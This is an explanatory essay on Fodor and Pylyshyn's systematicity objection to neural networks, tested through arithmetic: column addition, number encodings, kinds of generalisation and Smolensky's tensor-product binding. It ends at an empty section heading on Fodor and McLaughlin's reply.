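# The systematicity objection to neural networks and its tests in arithmetic

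## Neural networks, symbols and the ways a number can be new

The systematicity objection is that neural networks do not explain why thought is systematic, that is, why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised it in 1988 in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They defended the classical theory, on which the mind works somewhat like a digital computer: it stores structured expressions made of symbols and applies rules that depend on how the symbols fit together. Connectionists proposed instead that thinking comes from large numbers of simple connected units, whose connection strengths are usually learned from examples.

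The dispute began as one about human minds, but it also raises the question of whether any network that has learned from some examples will handle others built from the same parts. Arithmetic is unusually well suited to testing this. A person who knows how to add can in principle add any two numbers, including ones nobody has ever written down. Each sum has one right answer, and the experimenter can control exactly which numbers appear in training.

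### How a network learns

A neural network consists of units joined by weighted connections. Each unit holds a number, its activation. To compute its activation, a unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight on the connection and adds the results. Often it then maps the total into a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. The experimenter sets the activations of the input units, and activity passes through any hidden units to the output units, whose activations are the answer. The network stores information long term only in its weights.

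Learning therefore means changing the weights. The most widely used method is backpropagation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry describes as a cycle. The weights start at random values. For each example, the training program compares the network's output with the correct one and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. This typically repeats for hundreds of thousands of rounds.

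The smallest possible network has one input unit, one output unit and one weight between them. Suppose the task is to copy a number, and the weight starts at 0.5. An input of 4 gives an output of 2, which is too low by 2. A common rule changes the weight by the error times the input times a small constant. With a constant of 0.05, the change is 2 × 4 × 0.05 = 0.4, so the weight rises to 0.9. The same input now gives 3.6, the next correction raises the weight to 0.98, and after a few more rounds it is very close to 1. The network then copies 4, and also 7 and 5,000, which it was not trained on. A network with two input units and a weight of 1 on each connection adds its inputs.

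Larger networks rarely end up so tidy, and the training score doesn't show what they have learned, since a network may simply have memorised its examples. So experimenters hold some examples back and test on those. In a famous 1986 model, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn English verbs into their past tenses. It learned 460 verbs in about 200 rounds and then did fairly well on verbs outside the training set. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied that it did badly on some new regular verbs. Both observations were correct, because how well a network does on new examples depends on which ones the experimenter picks. Much of the argument about arithmetic depends on that choice.

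### Transformers

Current language models are transformers, networks that read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or one or more digits. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets tokens exchange information. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, the network scores how relevant each token and every earlier one are to that token, converts the scores into proportions that sum to 1, and mixes in information from those tokens in these proportions. The 8 in 478 can therefore affect a digit that the network writes several tokens later. But an 8 starts with the same list wherever it stands, so without further information the network would receive the same three lists for 478 and 874. Designers therefore add a position signal to each token.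 The simplest version is a learned list of numbers for each position. Training contains many examples of early positions and few of late ones, so the late signals may be poorly trained. Alternatives use a fixed mathematical pattern or encode how far apart two tokens are.

A transformer writes its answer one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. It is still trained by error correction. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, compare this training to a game in which a player guesses the next word of a text, is told the right word, and then guesses the one after.

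### Three ways to give a network a number

Before a network can add anything, someone has to decide how a number becomes a pattern of activation.

The most direct way to represent a number is with a single unit whose activation equals it, so that 478 is an activation of 478. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, gives the example of models of how children judge a balance beam, some of which use one unit for the number of weights on a side and set it to 3.0 when there are three. A larger number is then just a higher activation of the same unit. With one input unit, one output unit and a linear response, Marcus notes, a network can compute only functions of the form *mx* + *b*. It can copy or double any number, but it could never learn a telephone directory, because the phone numbers don't follow a formula of that kind.

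A network can also use one unit for each binary digit, so that 478 on ten units is 0111011110. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) points out that binary is compact. A scheme with a separate unit for every number needs a thousand units to cover 0 to 999, while *n* binary units reach 2ⁿ − 1, so ten of them reach 1,023. But the codes overlap. Those for 2 and 3 are 10 and 11, which share an active unit, so no single unit identifies either number.

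Language models get numbers in a third form, as a string of tokens, such as 4, 7, 8 for 478. The transformers in *From Interpolation to Extrapolation* (2023) used a vocabulary of 15 tokens (the ten digits, a plus sign, a multiplication sign and three markers). These tokens can express any whole number, so a network can be tested on numbers of any length without new signs. But a token can also hold several digits. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 receives numbers in groups of three digits starting from the left, while Google's Gemini 2.5 appears to receive them one digit at a time. For GPT-5, 1234 + 567 therefore becomes 123 and 4, plus 567, so the tokens don't match the columns a child would line up on paper.

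### The column method, and the table it replaces

Adding 478 and 356 by hand takes three steps. In the units column, 8 + 6 = 14, so write 4 and carry 1. In the tens column, 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1. In the hundreds column, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so write 8. The answer is 834.

Every step follows one rule. For digits *a* and *b* and an incoming carry *c*:

- write (*a* + *b* + *c*) mod 10, which is the remainder after dividing by ten;
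- carry 1 if *a* + *b* + *c* is at least 10, and otherwise carry 0.

The carry starts at 0 and never exceeds 1, because the largest possible column sum is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. If a carry remains after the last column, it becomes the first digit of the answer. With ten values for *a*, ten for *b* and two for *c*, the rule covers 200 cases, which are enough to add numbers of any length.

The alternative is to store every sum in a table. A table for two numbers from 0 to 999 has 1,000 × 1,000 = one million entries, and none of them helps with a four-digit number. Extending the table to 9,999 takes a hundred million entries. The sum 478 + 356 fills in one entry of the million, but it contains three of the 200 column cases: (8, 6, 0), (7, 5, 1) and (4, 3, 1). Five hundred random sums cover nearly all of the column cases but only a twentieth of one percent of the table.

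The letters *a*, *b* and *c* are variables, which the classical side says thought requires. According to Marcus, an operation over a variable works the same way whether or not the value is familiar, while looking something up in a list of memorised pairs does not count as applying a rule. He is especially interested in functions that give a new output for every new input, such as adding 356 to a number, because memorised answers are no use for them.

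The contrast is a little less stark than it sounds, because someone could memorise the 200 column cases, as most schoolchildren more or less do. The method is general because the same 200 cases apply in every column. A network could learn all of them for the units column and fail to use them in the fifth, or it could treat every column alike and lack some of the cases. These two failures need separate tests.

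Carries travel from right to left, so the first digit of an answer can depend on the last digits of the question. For example, 499 + 500 is 999, but 499 + 501 is 1,000. This makes the method awkward for anything that writes from left to right. *From Interpolation to Extrapolation* therefore had its networks write answers backwards, so that 0123 + 0748 produced 1780, which is 0871 reversed.

### Four kinds of new case

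Suppose a network has learned from sums of numbers between 0 and 999. A test on "new" sums could mean at least four things.

The mildest kind of novelty is an unseen pair of numbers inside the training range. The network has seen 478 in some sums and 356 in others, but never the two together. *Neural Execution Engines* (2020) reports 100% accuracy on held-out pairs for a network trained on all 256 numbers that fit in eight binary digits. Accuracy stayed high even when only 64 of the 256 numbers appeared in training. That is a harder test, but a random quarter of the numbers almost certainly includes both a 0 and a 1 in each of the eight places, so the unseen numbers were new combinations of digits the network had already seen in each place. Researchers call tests inside the training range interpolation and tests outside it extrapolation.

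Then there is a larger quantity, such as 5,000 on a unit that never went above 999 in training.

If the numbers in training have at most three digit tokens, a fourth token occupies a position that none of them reached, and the network has to carry out an extra step. Larger numbers usually have more tokens, but this depends on how the digits are grouped. The networks in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) read numbers in pairs of digits, so that 247 becomes 02 47, and they usually trained on numbers of one to five digits. A six-digit number is larger than any of these but takes three tokens, the same as a five-digit number. Numbers of seven to ten digits take four or five. The paper scores six-digit numbers separately from these longer ones.

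The last kind of new number has a digit or sign in a place where it never appeared in training. Marcus gives an example with four training items, 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, in which the correct output is always a copy of the input. Almost everyone says the output for 1111 should be 1111. But the rightmost digit was 0 throughout training, so 1110 fits the evidence equally well, and some networks give that answer because of how error correction changes their weights. In a more extreme version, the experimenter replaces the ten digits with unfamiliar symbols and keeps the arithmetic the same.

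This kind of novelty can enter a test unnoticed. When digits are written in pairs, a five-digit number begins with a token between 01 and 09, as in 01 23 45. The six-digit number 12 34 56 also has three tokens, but it begins with 12, which never appeared at the start of a three-token number in training. A test of larger quantities with no extra tokens is therefore also, in part, a test of tokens in positions where they never appeared in training.

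Whether a number is new, and in what way, depends on the encoding:

| Training numbers | Test number | One unit for the quantity | Ten binary units | Digit tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 999 | 1,005 | Larger than any in training | Each unit takes a value it took before | One token more than any in training |
| 0 to 999 | 5,000 | Larger than any in training | Does not fit; needs 13 units | One token more than any in training |
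| Even numbers, 0 to 998 | 479 | Lies between familiar values | Last unit is 1 for the first time | 9 stands last for the first time |

Researchers who study language have drawn similar distinctions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Hadley described grades of systematicity. The weakest requires a network only to recognise new sequences of words, which connectionists have clearly achieved. Strong systematicity requires it to handle "Mary" as the subject of a sentence even if "Mary" was never a subject during training. In arithmetic, the weakest grade is like handling an unseen pair of numbers, and strong systematicity is like handling a digit in a position where it never appeared during training.

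Experiments with arithmetic test different kinds of novelty, and the same network often succeeds on one kind and fails on another. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018), researchers trained networks to add up series of ten handwritten digits. Standard designs did well on new series of ten but failed completely on series of 100 and 1,000, which were longer and also had larger totals.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that these failures share a cause. Many networks are built out of straight-line pieces and extend the outermost piece beyond the data, which works for addition but fails for squares. A network that represents each item by weights fitted to that item has no fitted weights for an item absent from training. They attribute both failures to fitting an approximation where the exact rule was needed, and argue that a network that computes the exact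 rule would avoid both. If they are right, testing on unseen pairs inside the training range is the least informative test as well as the mildest, because a good enough approximation can score as well as the exact rule.

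## Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument, and where addition enters it

The 1988 argument would still stand if a network passed all of these tests, because Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking why minds have the abilities they have, and in particular why certain abilities always occur together. They thought the form of mental representations explained this, and that connectionists had the form wrong. Addition comes up only briefly in their paper, as an example they expect nobody to dispute.

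### What the two sides disagree about

Connectionists and classicists both hold that the mind contains representations, which are states that stand for things. A connectionist who labels a unit "dog" in a diagram is saying what activity in that unit stands for. Neither side doubts that the brain consists of neurons, or that someone could wire up a network to work like a digital computer. They disagree about two claims, which the classical side makes and the connectionist side, as Fodor and Pylyshyn describe it, does not:

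- Some mental representations have constituents, which are parts that are themselves representations. Whatever represents the thought that John loves Mary contains something that represents John.
- Mental processes respond to the way those constituents fit together.

Their example is the inference from "A and B" to "A". A simple network might have one node for "A and B" and another for "A", connected so that activity in the first excites the second. A classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The expression A&B on the tape contains the symbol A. In the network, the only A is in the label, which the designer wrote for human readers. Swapping the labels would not change how the network runs, but changing the symbols on the tape would change what the classical machine does.

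A network could likewise have a node labelled "478 + 356" that excites a node labelled "834". It would produce the correct sum without adding, because the connection would work the same way whatever the labels were.

Spreading a representation over many units does not answer the objection, because the units still have to stand for the right things. Some connectionists proposed units that combine a person with a role, so that the thought that John loves Mary activates John-subject, loves and Mary-object. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would activate the same six units as the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. More specific units could distinguish the two thoughts, but the network would soon need about as many units as there are sentences. Also, John-subject and John-object would be unrelated units with similar names,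 so a mind could have one without the other. A network with separate units for a 4 in the tens place and a 4 in the hundreds place has a similar problem.

According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, a classical machine can have its whole program wired in, as long as the symbols it works on are explicit, so the classical view doesn't require rules written down in the head. A pocket calculator, for example, has digits in its memory, but its circuits carry the 1 without consulting a written rule. A network could likewise count as classical even if its weights contained no rule for carrying, but it would need representations of the digits and operations that depend on how the digits are arranged.

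### Productivity, and knowing how to add

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that constituents explain four features of thought: productivity, systematicity, compositionality and the coherence of inference. Productivity is the capacity, in principle, to think unboundedly many thoughts. A finite brain can't have a separate unstructured representation for each thought, so it must build most of them out of parts.

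Nobody understands more than a finite number of sentences, so the claim that linguistic capacity is unbounded has to be about what a person's knowledge would allow. Fodor and Pylyshyn write that knowledge of a language supports an unbounded capacity, much as knowledge of addition "supports an unbounded number of sums". Their evidence is that people often do better with more time, more motivation, or pencil and paper. Someone who fails to add two eight-digit numbers in her head and then succeeds on paper has learned nothing about addition in between. Linguists call what a person knows her competence and what she manages on a given occasion her performance.

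The assumption of productivity also rules out what Fodor and Pylyshyn call an inappropriate trick, storing every input-output pair that defines a function. The million-entry table for adding numbers up to 999 is an example. Somebody using the table and somebody using the column method give the same answers on three-digit numbers, so a theorist has to distinguish them only when idealising to larger numbers.

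Rumelhart and McClelland, who built the past-tense network, rejected the idealisation and denied that productive capacities are essential to human thinking. Their evidence was the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved." It is grammatical (the girl hit the boy, the boy kissed the man, and the man moved), but hardly anyone can follow it because its clauses are nested inside one another. A productive grammar would handle it without difficulty.

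Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that we should expect this difficulty if an unbounded competence has to work with a limited memory. People easily understand other sentences with clauses inside clauses, such as "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". To refute productivity, Rumelhart and McClelland would have to show that people can't handle any such structure.

This seems right about the sentences, but the distinction between competence and performance can be used to excuse almost any error. If every error is a lapse of performance, no error can show that the competence is missing. To find out what a failure means, one has to remove the suspected limit and see whether the failure goes away. A person who loses track of the carries in her head will improve when she has a pencil and paper. But a child who answers 71,214 to 478 + 356, because she writes the total of each column in full,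 will keep making that mistake on paper.

Some lapses have nothing to do with memory. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) gives the example of a person who stumbles over "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" because of a bad experience with someone called Bill, though her grasp of such sentences may still be perfectly systematic.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that no argument from first principles can settle whether to idealise in this way. They would judge the idealisation by whether it leads to successful science, and they think it has done so in linguistics and the study of reasoning.

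### Memory that can grow

They also argue that networks could not be productive even in principle. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, has a fixed program that reads and writes symbols on a tape. If it runs out of room, somebody can add tape without changing the program. A network has no tape, so giving it more memory means adding units. New units need new connections, and the connections determine what the network computes. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that connectionist systems can't have expandable memory and so can't be productive.

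If a network receives each digit of a three-digit number on its own group of ten units, a four-digit number needs ten more units, and training on three-digit numbers has not set the weights on their connections. A person who goes from three digits to four just moves one column further left.

Addition is an odd case for this argument, though, because the column method requires remembering only the carry from one column to the next. A machine with two internal states, one for each value of the carry, can therefore add two numbers of any length, provided it receives them one column at a time from the right and writes down each digit of the answer as it goes. Fodor and Pylyshyn put machines with a fixed number of states in the same class as networks, yet this one is fully productive at addition. No machine with a fixed number of states can multiply two numbers of any length in this way, because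 the amount it has to remember between columns grows with their length.

The argument about memory is strongest against a network that has to hold the whole problem at once, and much weaker against one that can write down its work and read it back, as language models do with a scratchpad.

According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, connectionists mostly accepted that their networks were not productive and denied that minds are productive either. This left the two sides at an impasse, so Fodor and Pylyshyn looked for a premise that connectionists would find harder to reject.

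### Systematicity and the phrase book

That premise is systematicity, the claim that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. It doesn't assume that a mind can have infinitely many thoughts, since a mind with only a few thousand could be systematic too.

To illustrate language ability without systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine someone learning English from an enormous phrase book. Because each page can be learned without the others, the learner could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, or that it is raining. No native speaker is like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind made up of such unrelated abilities "punctate".

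In the classical explanation, a speaker knows that a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that "loves" is a verb. These facts make "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" all sentences, so the speaker can understand all four. If thoughts have constituents in the same way, anyone who can think one of the corresponding thoughts can think the others.

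Kenneth Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, suggests reading the connection as a counterfactual: a person would not be able to think one of the thoughts unless she could think the other. He compares two ways a mind might represent the four thoughts. In the first, the mind has separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, so if it loses the symbol for loving, it loses all four thoughts. In the second, each thought has a single unstructured symbol, which Aizawa writes as ◆, ♥, ♣ and ♠. This mind could lose ♥ and keep ♣, and the theory gives no reason to expect otherwise.

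Someone who learned addition as if from a phrase book could know that 478 + 356 is 834 and still be unable to work out 478 + 357. People who can add don't have such gaps. But the 200 column cases do resemble a phrase book, since a child can learn any of them without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn say the phrase-book model does fit vocabulary, because someone can know what "cat" refers to and have no idea what "deciduous conifer" refers to. In their terms, the column cases would be something like the vocabulary of addition, and the method for combining them would be its grammar.

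How systematic thought is remains disputed. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend their claim of systematicity to animals, suggesting that an animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They offer this as a bet, not an experimental result. Some critics answered that thought is not systematic at all, and McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, defended the claim against them. Aizawa thinks we should ask why thought is as systematic as it is. A few exceptions then don't defeat the argument, because a theory that allows arbitrary gaps has trouble explaining even moderate systematicity.

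### Compositionality and the coherence of inference

When the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think another, the two thoughts are also related in meaning. Someone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John, but this ability has no special connection with understanding "2 + 2 = 4". To explain this, Fodor and Pylyshyn also need to assume compositionality, the principle that a word makes roughly the same contribution to the meaning of every expression in which it occurs. Idioms are exceptions, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that the man died.

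Written numbers are highly compositional. The digit 4 contributes four of the unit its place stands for, which is hundreds in 478 and ones in 834.

Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, had suggested that meanings vary somewhat with context and bear only a family resemblance to one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply with an inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" means something slightly different each time, it is hard to see why the conclusion follows. Smolensky would need to say how similar the meanings must be for the inference to hold, and he had not.

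The last of the four features is that people make the same kind of inference wherever it applies. Someone who infers P from "P and Q" also infers P from "P and Q and R". In a classical system, one operation does both. If minds were networks with a separate node for each premise, some could simplify premises with one, three or five parts but not those with two, four or six, or simplify only premises acquired on a particular day. Such minds do not seem to exist.

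The equivalent in arithmetic would be a mind that could add three-digit and five-digit numbers but not four-digit ones. A mind that failed only on long numbers would be different. Fodor and Pylyshyn say in a footnote that it would be neither surprising nor interesting if a mind could make an inference from short premises but not the same inference from long ones. So a network that fails on numbers longer than any in its training does not violate systematicity as they define it. It lacks productivity, a feature of cognition that connectionists had already refused to grant. Irregular gaps within the range of lengths a network can handle would be better evidence that it is punctate.

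### One fact for adding and subtracting

In *Constituent similarity and systematicity* (2000), Steven Phillips uses arithmetic to show what it means for two abilities to share a representation. Suppose a system stores the fact that 1 + 2 = 3 as a one-way link from 1 + 2 to 3. It can add 1 and 2, but to work out 3 − 2 it needs another link, from 3 − 2 to 1, and it could have either link without the other. Now suppose it stores the three numbers in a single relation, R(1, 2, 3), and can fill in whichever number is missing. Given R(1, 2, ?), it returns 3, and given R(?, 2, 3), it returns 1. Both abilities come from the same state, so a system with one has the other.

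Phillips says that if everyone who can add can also subtract, this would count against the one-way links and in favour of the relation. He means this only as an illustration. The condition itself is doubtful, since schools teach addition first and many children can add for some time before they can subtract.

The example also shows that a system can be systematic without being productive. In a table with a million entries of the form R(478, 356, 834), the same entries would serve for both addition and subtraction, but none would cover adding a four-digit number.

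### The dilemma

A connectionist can build a network without constituents, but then nothing about it explains why the abilities occur together. Or she can build one with constituents and with processes that respond to them, but then, according to Fodor and Pylyshyn, she has built a classical system out of connectionist parts. As McLaughlin puts it, connectionism is not an adequate theory of the mind if it can't explain systematicity, and it is not an alternative to the classical theory if it explains systematicity by implementing a classical system.

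Fodor and Pylyshyn also consider a middle position, in which representations have constituents but the mind only forms associations among them, much as David Hume thought. They reject it because the strength of an association depends on how often two ideas have occurred together, not on their structure, so mental processes would make no use of the structure that the representations have.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept the second half of the dilemma, writing that they have "no objection at all" to networks as theories of how the brain implements a classical mind. In much of the last part of their paper, they argue that the usual points in favour of connectionism are about implementation. Neurons are slow, so the brain must do many things at once, and brains often keep working after some damage, but these facts concern the hardware. A VAX, a common computer of the time, had electrical activity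 throughout the machine at every moment, yet it could run a program one step at a time. Similarly, scientists who study the molecules in rocks don't claim that their work eliminates mountains from geology.

Fodor and Pylyshyn add that connectionists who took this option would have to describe their networks as working on structures of symbols, and could no longer claim to be replacing the classical theory. Connectionist work might then put no more limits on theories of thought than biochemistry does. They also leave connectionists a more modest role, in which networks model only those mental processes that consist of drawing statistical inferences.

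Arithmetic fits the dilemma awkwardly because the column method is already a classical procedure, in which a rule applies to symbols by position. If a trained network were found to use this method, Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that it only implements a classical system, and their theory of the mind would be unaffected. But that reply would be a little dismissive. If training on examples regularly produced networks that add by columns, we would learn something about where classical structure can come from, which the classical theory does not tell us.

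### Why correct answers are not enough

A connectionist could build only systematic networks by ensuring that any network with a node for *aRb* (*a* stands in some relation *R* to *b*) also has one for *bRa*. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipate this reply. They argue that one must explain what mechanism makes all minds systematic, not just stipulate that they are.

Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the point with a language that has just four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. The simplest way for a network to represent it is probably a list with four entries, which would work perfectly. But suppose that every mind that speaks the language has all four sentences. The list doesn't explain this, because a list with only three entries is equally possible. An analysis that breaks the sentences into *a*, *b* and *R* does explain it. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that the brain might still store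 the sentences as a list, but they claim that some level of description has to account for the pattern.

A network's answers to arithmetic problems can therefore show whether it behaves systematically, but not why. If it adds 478 + 356 correctly but fails on 356 + 478, it is not systematic, whatever the explanation. If it gets every sum right, it behaves systematically, but this still needs explaining, since a full table of sums would do the same.

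Learning might supply the missing mechanism. In *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?* (1998), Phillips argues that if it does, researchers need a standard for how far a network should generalise from its training, and that this standard should come from people. An exact standard is hard to set because experimenters can't control what people already know. But they can look for a minimum level of generalisation that people clearly reach and rule out any kind of network that falls short of it.

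This lets researchers test by experiment whether a kind of network explains systematicity. A single network that adds correctly might have had lucky starting weights or a helpful set of examples. But if networks of a certain kind learned to add systematically from almost any starting weights and any reasonable set of examples, the kind of network and the way it learns would begin to look like an explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote in 1988 that the only known mechanism that could produce systematicity throughout the mind was classical.

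### Does the classical theory explain systematicity?

The most damaging objection came from people who accepted the demand for an explanation and applied it to both sides, as Aizawa did in a 2002 book. Phillips's 2007 review of the book, *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, explains the objection with a comparison from astronomy. Seen from the Earth, planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could account for this by adding extra circles to their paths. In Copernicus's theory, the backward motion follows from the Earth and the other planets going round the Sun. Both theories fit the observations, but only Copernicus's explains them, because Ptolemy's circles are ad hoc, and he had no other reason to add them.

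Connectionism is in Ptolemy's position if some networks are systematic, others are not, and connectionists just assume that minds are networks of the systematic sort. But the classical theory is in the same position. Phillips describes a small grammar in which a sentence consists of a subject, "loves" and an object, and either John or Mary can fill each role. It produces both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". If the subject can only be John and the object can only be Mary, the grammar still has constituents and its rules still respond to structure, but it produces only "John loves Mary". Similarly, a program for column addition that always writes 0 in the fifth column would be a bad program but still a classical one.

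The philosopher Robert Hadley had noticed this symmetry. He thought both theories explain systematicity, because each makes it inevitable given suitable extra assumptions. Aizawa (2003) disagrees. Ptolemy's theory also made the planets' apparent backward motion inevitable once he had added extra circles. Aizawa thinks an explanation has to do this without arbitrary assumptions, and that neither theory does.

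The usual defence is that classical systems are systematic by default. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already said that a classical theory would have to "go out of its way" to produce a mind with gaps. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that one can build a symbolic system with gaps, and show what building one requires. Suppose a system can represent one person introducing a second to a third, and any name can fill any of the three places. To prevent some of the combinations, a designer has to sort the names into groups and write a rule about which group can go where. This makes the system more complicated, and somebody would have to justify the complication.

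This defence has some force, but it depends on how the simple system is set up. If a grammar has one category of noun phrase for both subjects and objects, systematicity is automatic and gaps need extra rules. If it has separate lists of subjects and objects, as in Phillips's example, systematicity depends on the two lists happening to match. As evidence that people have one category, Fodor and Pylyshyn cite Steven Pinker's finding that children never go through a stage of treating noun phrases differently as subjects and as objects. But the classical theory would have allowed the opposite finding. Similarly, an addition program can apply one rule to every column or have a separate rule for each. The version with one rule is shorter, but both are classical.

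Phillips and Wilson (2011), in *Categorial Compositionality II*, point out that the classical theory makes another unexplained assumption, that the way a system builds its expressions matches the way its processes take them apart. In arithmetic, one can write the sign first, as in + 2 3, or last, as in 2 3 +. Either convention works, but if a system used both, a process that looked for the numbers after the sign would work on some sums and fail on others. The idea of a symbol system doesn't require a single convention.

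Their repair uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the arrows between them. Applied to the mind, the objects are sets of mental states and the arrows are processes that take one state to another. Two arrows can combine into one. Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, use a construction called an adjunction to specify which abilities belong together. *Experimental evidence for compositional syntax in bird calls*, a commentary on birdsong, explains that each ability in a related group combines a universal arrow, which the whole group shares, with an arrow specific to that ability. For addition, very roughly, the universal arrow would be adding, and the specific arrow would supply 478 and 356. A mind that has the universal arrow and can combine it with the specific ones has every ability in the group, and a mind without it has none. Because the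 construction allows exactly one specific arrow for each ability, it avoids the arbitrary choices that were a problem for the other theories.

This is a more exact account of what systematicity requires, but it favours neither symbols nor networks, since either might have the required structure. It also doesn't explain how a brain acquires that structure, and Fodor and Pylyshyn asked connectionists a version of that question in 1988. Phillips and Wilson (2016), in *Systematicity and a Categorical Theory of Cognitive Architecture*, acknowledge that after decades of debate cognitive scientists had not agreed on an explanation of systematicity.

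## Two networks built to answer the argument: Smolensky's tensor products and Chalmers's sentence encoder

Connectionists answered the 1988 dilemma by building networks. To escape it, a network needed representations with parts, and processes that responded to those parts, but it couldn't just be a classical symbol system built from units. Paul Smolensky and David Chalmers each claimed to have such a network.

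Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, writes that his work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He agreed that networks need a way to represent structured things such as sentences. But he thought a network that merely implemented a symbol system would be "just as brittle" as the original, so he wanted to keep the structure and change the processing.

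### Digits and places as patterns of activity

Smolensky describes a structure by listing what fills each of its roles. In the number 12, the digit 1 fills the tens place and the digit 2 fills the units place. The digits are the fillers and the places are the roles. Each filler and each role has its own vector, a list of numbers that serves as a pattern of activity, and the designer can choose the vectors freely. Suppose every vector has two numbers:

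- the digit 1 is (1, 2) and the digit 2 is (3, 1);
- the tens place is (2, 1) and the units place is (1, 1).

If the network only added the vectors for a number's digits, 12 and 21 would both come out as (4, 3). Smolensky's network first binds each digit to its place by multiplying every number in the digit's vector by every number in the place's vector. The result is a grid called an outer product or tensor product. For a 1 in the tens place, the first row is 1 × 2 and 1 × 1, and the second row is 2 × 2 and 2 × 1. The network has one unit for each cell of the grid, and it represents a number by adding its digits' grids cell by cell. In the table, a slash separates the two rows of each grid.

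| Number | Tens digit bound to its place | Units digit bound to its place | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 1 / 4 2 | 3 3 / 1 1 | 5 4 / 5 3 |
| 21 | 6 3 / 2 1 | 1 1 / 2 2 | 7 4 / 4 3 |

The same two digits in swapped places now give different grids. The network can also recover the digits from a grid. To find the tens digit, it uses two multipliers that give 1 when applied to the vector for the tens place and 0 when applied to the vector for the units place. The multipliers 1 and −1 do this, because 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0. Applied to the rows of the grid for 12, they give 5 − 4 = 1 and 5 − 3 = 2, which is (1, 2), the vector for the digit 1. For the units digit, the multipliers −1 and 2 give −5 + 8 = 3 and −5 + 6 = 1, which is (3, 1), the vector for the digit 2. These multipliers work for every two-digit number, whatever vectors the designer picks for the other eight digits.

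Smolensky shows that most earlier connectionist representations of structure were special cases of this scheme. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, had seven groups of input units, one for each of seven successive letters. In his terms, each letter position was a role, represented by a vector with a single active unit. In the general version, every unit can take part in representing every digit in every place.

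### Why the places run out

Smolensky proves that this method recovers every filler exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With two units, at most two vectors can be independent. If the network above needs a hundreds place, its vector has to be a weighted sum of the ones for tens and units, such as (3, 2), which is the two added together. A digit in the hundreds place then contributes the same as it would in both of the other places combined, so 100 and 011 produce the same grid, whatever vector stands for 0. Another choice might avoid this clash, but no multipliers could then pick out the hundreds digit and ignore the other two.

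*n* independent vectors need at least *n* units, so the number of units for places fixes the longest number that the network can hold exactly. A network with three such units can hold 478, but needs a fourth to hold 4,780. This limit is an example of Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that a network can't gain memory without gaining units and connections. Tensor products can make a network systematic within a certain length, but not productive.

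Smolensky's partial remedy is to let the memory get gradually worse instead of stopping at a limit. Suppose each place has a random vector of length 1 over *N* units, and the network looks up a digit using its place's vector as the multipliers. Digits in other places then intrude on the answer, more strongly the more alike the places' vectors are. He calculates that the average intrusion shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. With 100 units, the expected intrusions add up to as much as the correct signal at about 13 digits. He calls this estimate very conservative, because many of the errors would cancel. But errors matter more in arithmetic than in language, because one wrong digit makes a sum wrong, while a slightly blurred memory of a sentence may still be useful.

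The limit comes from restricting the readout of digits to multiplying and adding. A single unit whose activation equals the number is also a tensor product code. Its roles are the one-number vectors 10 and 1, so 12 is 1 × 10 + 2 × 1. It can hold numbers of any length, but recovering the tens digit requires dividing by ten and discarding the remainder, which no fixed multiplier can do.

### Fodor and McLaughlin's reply

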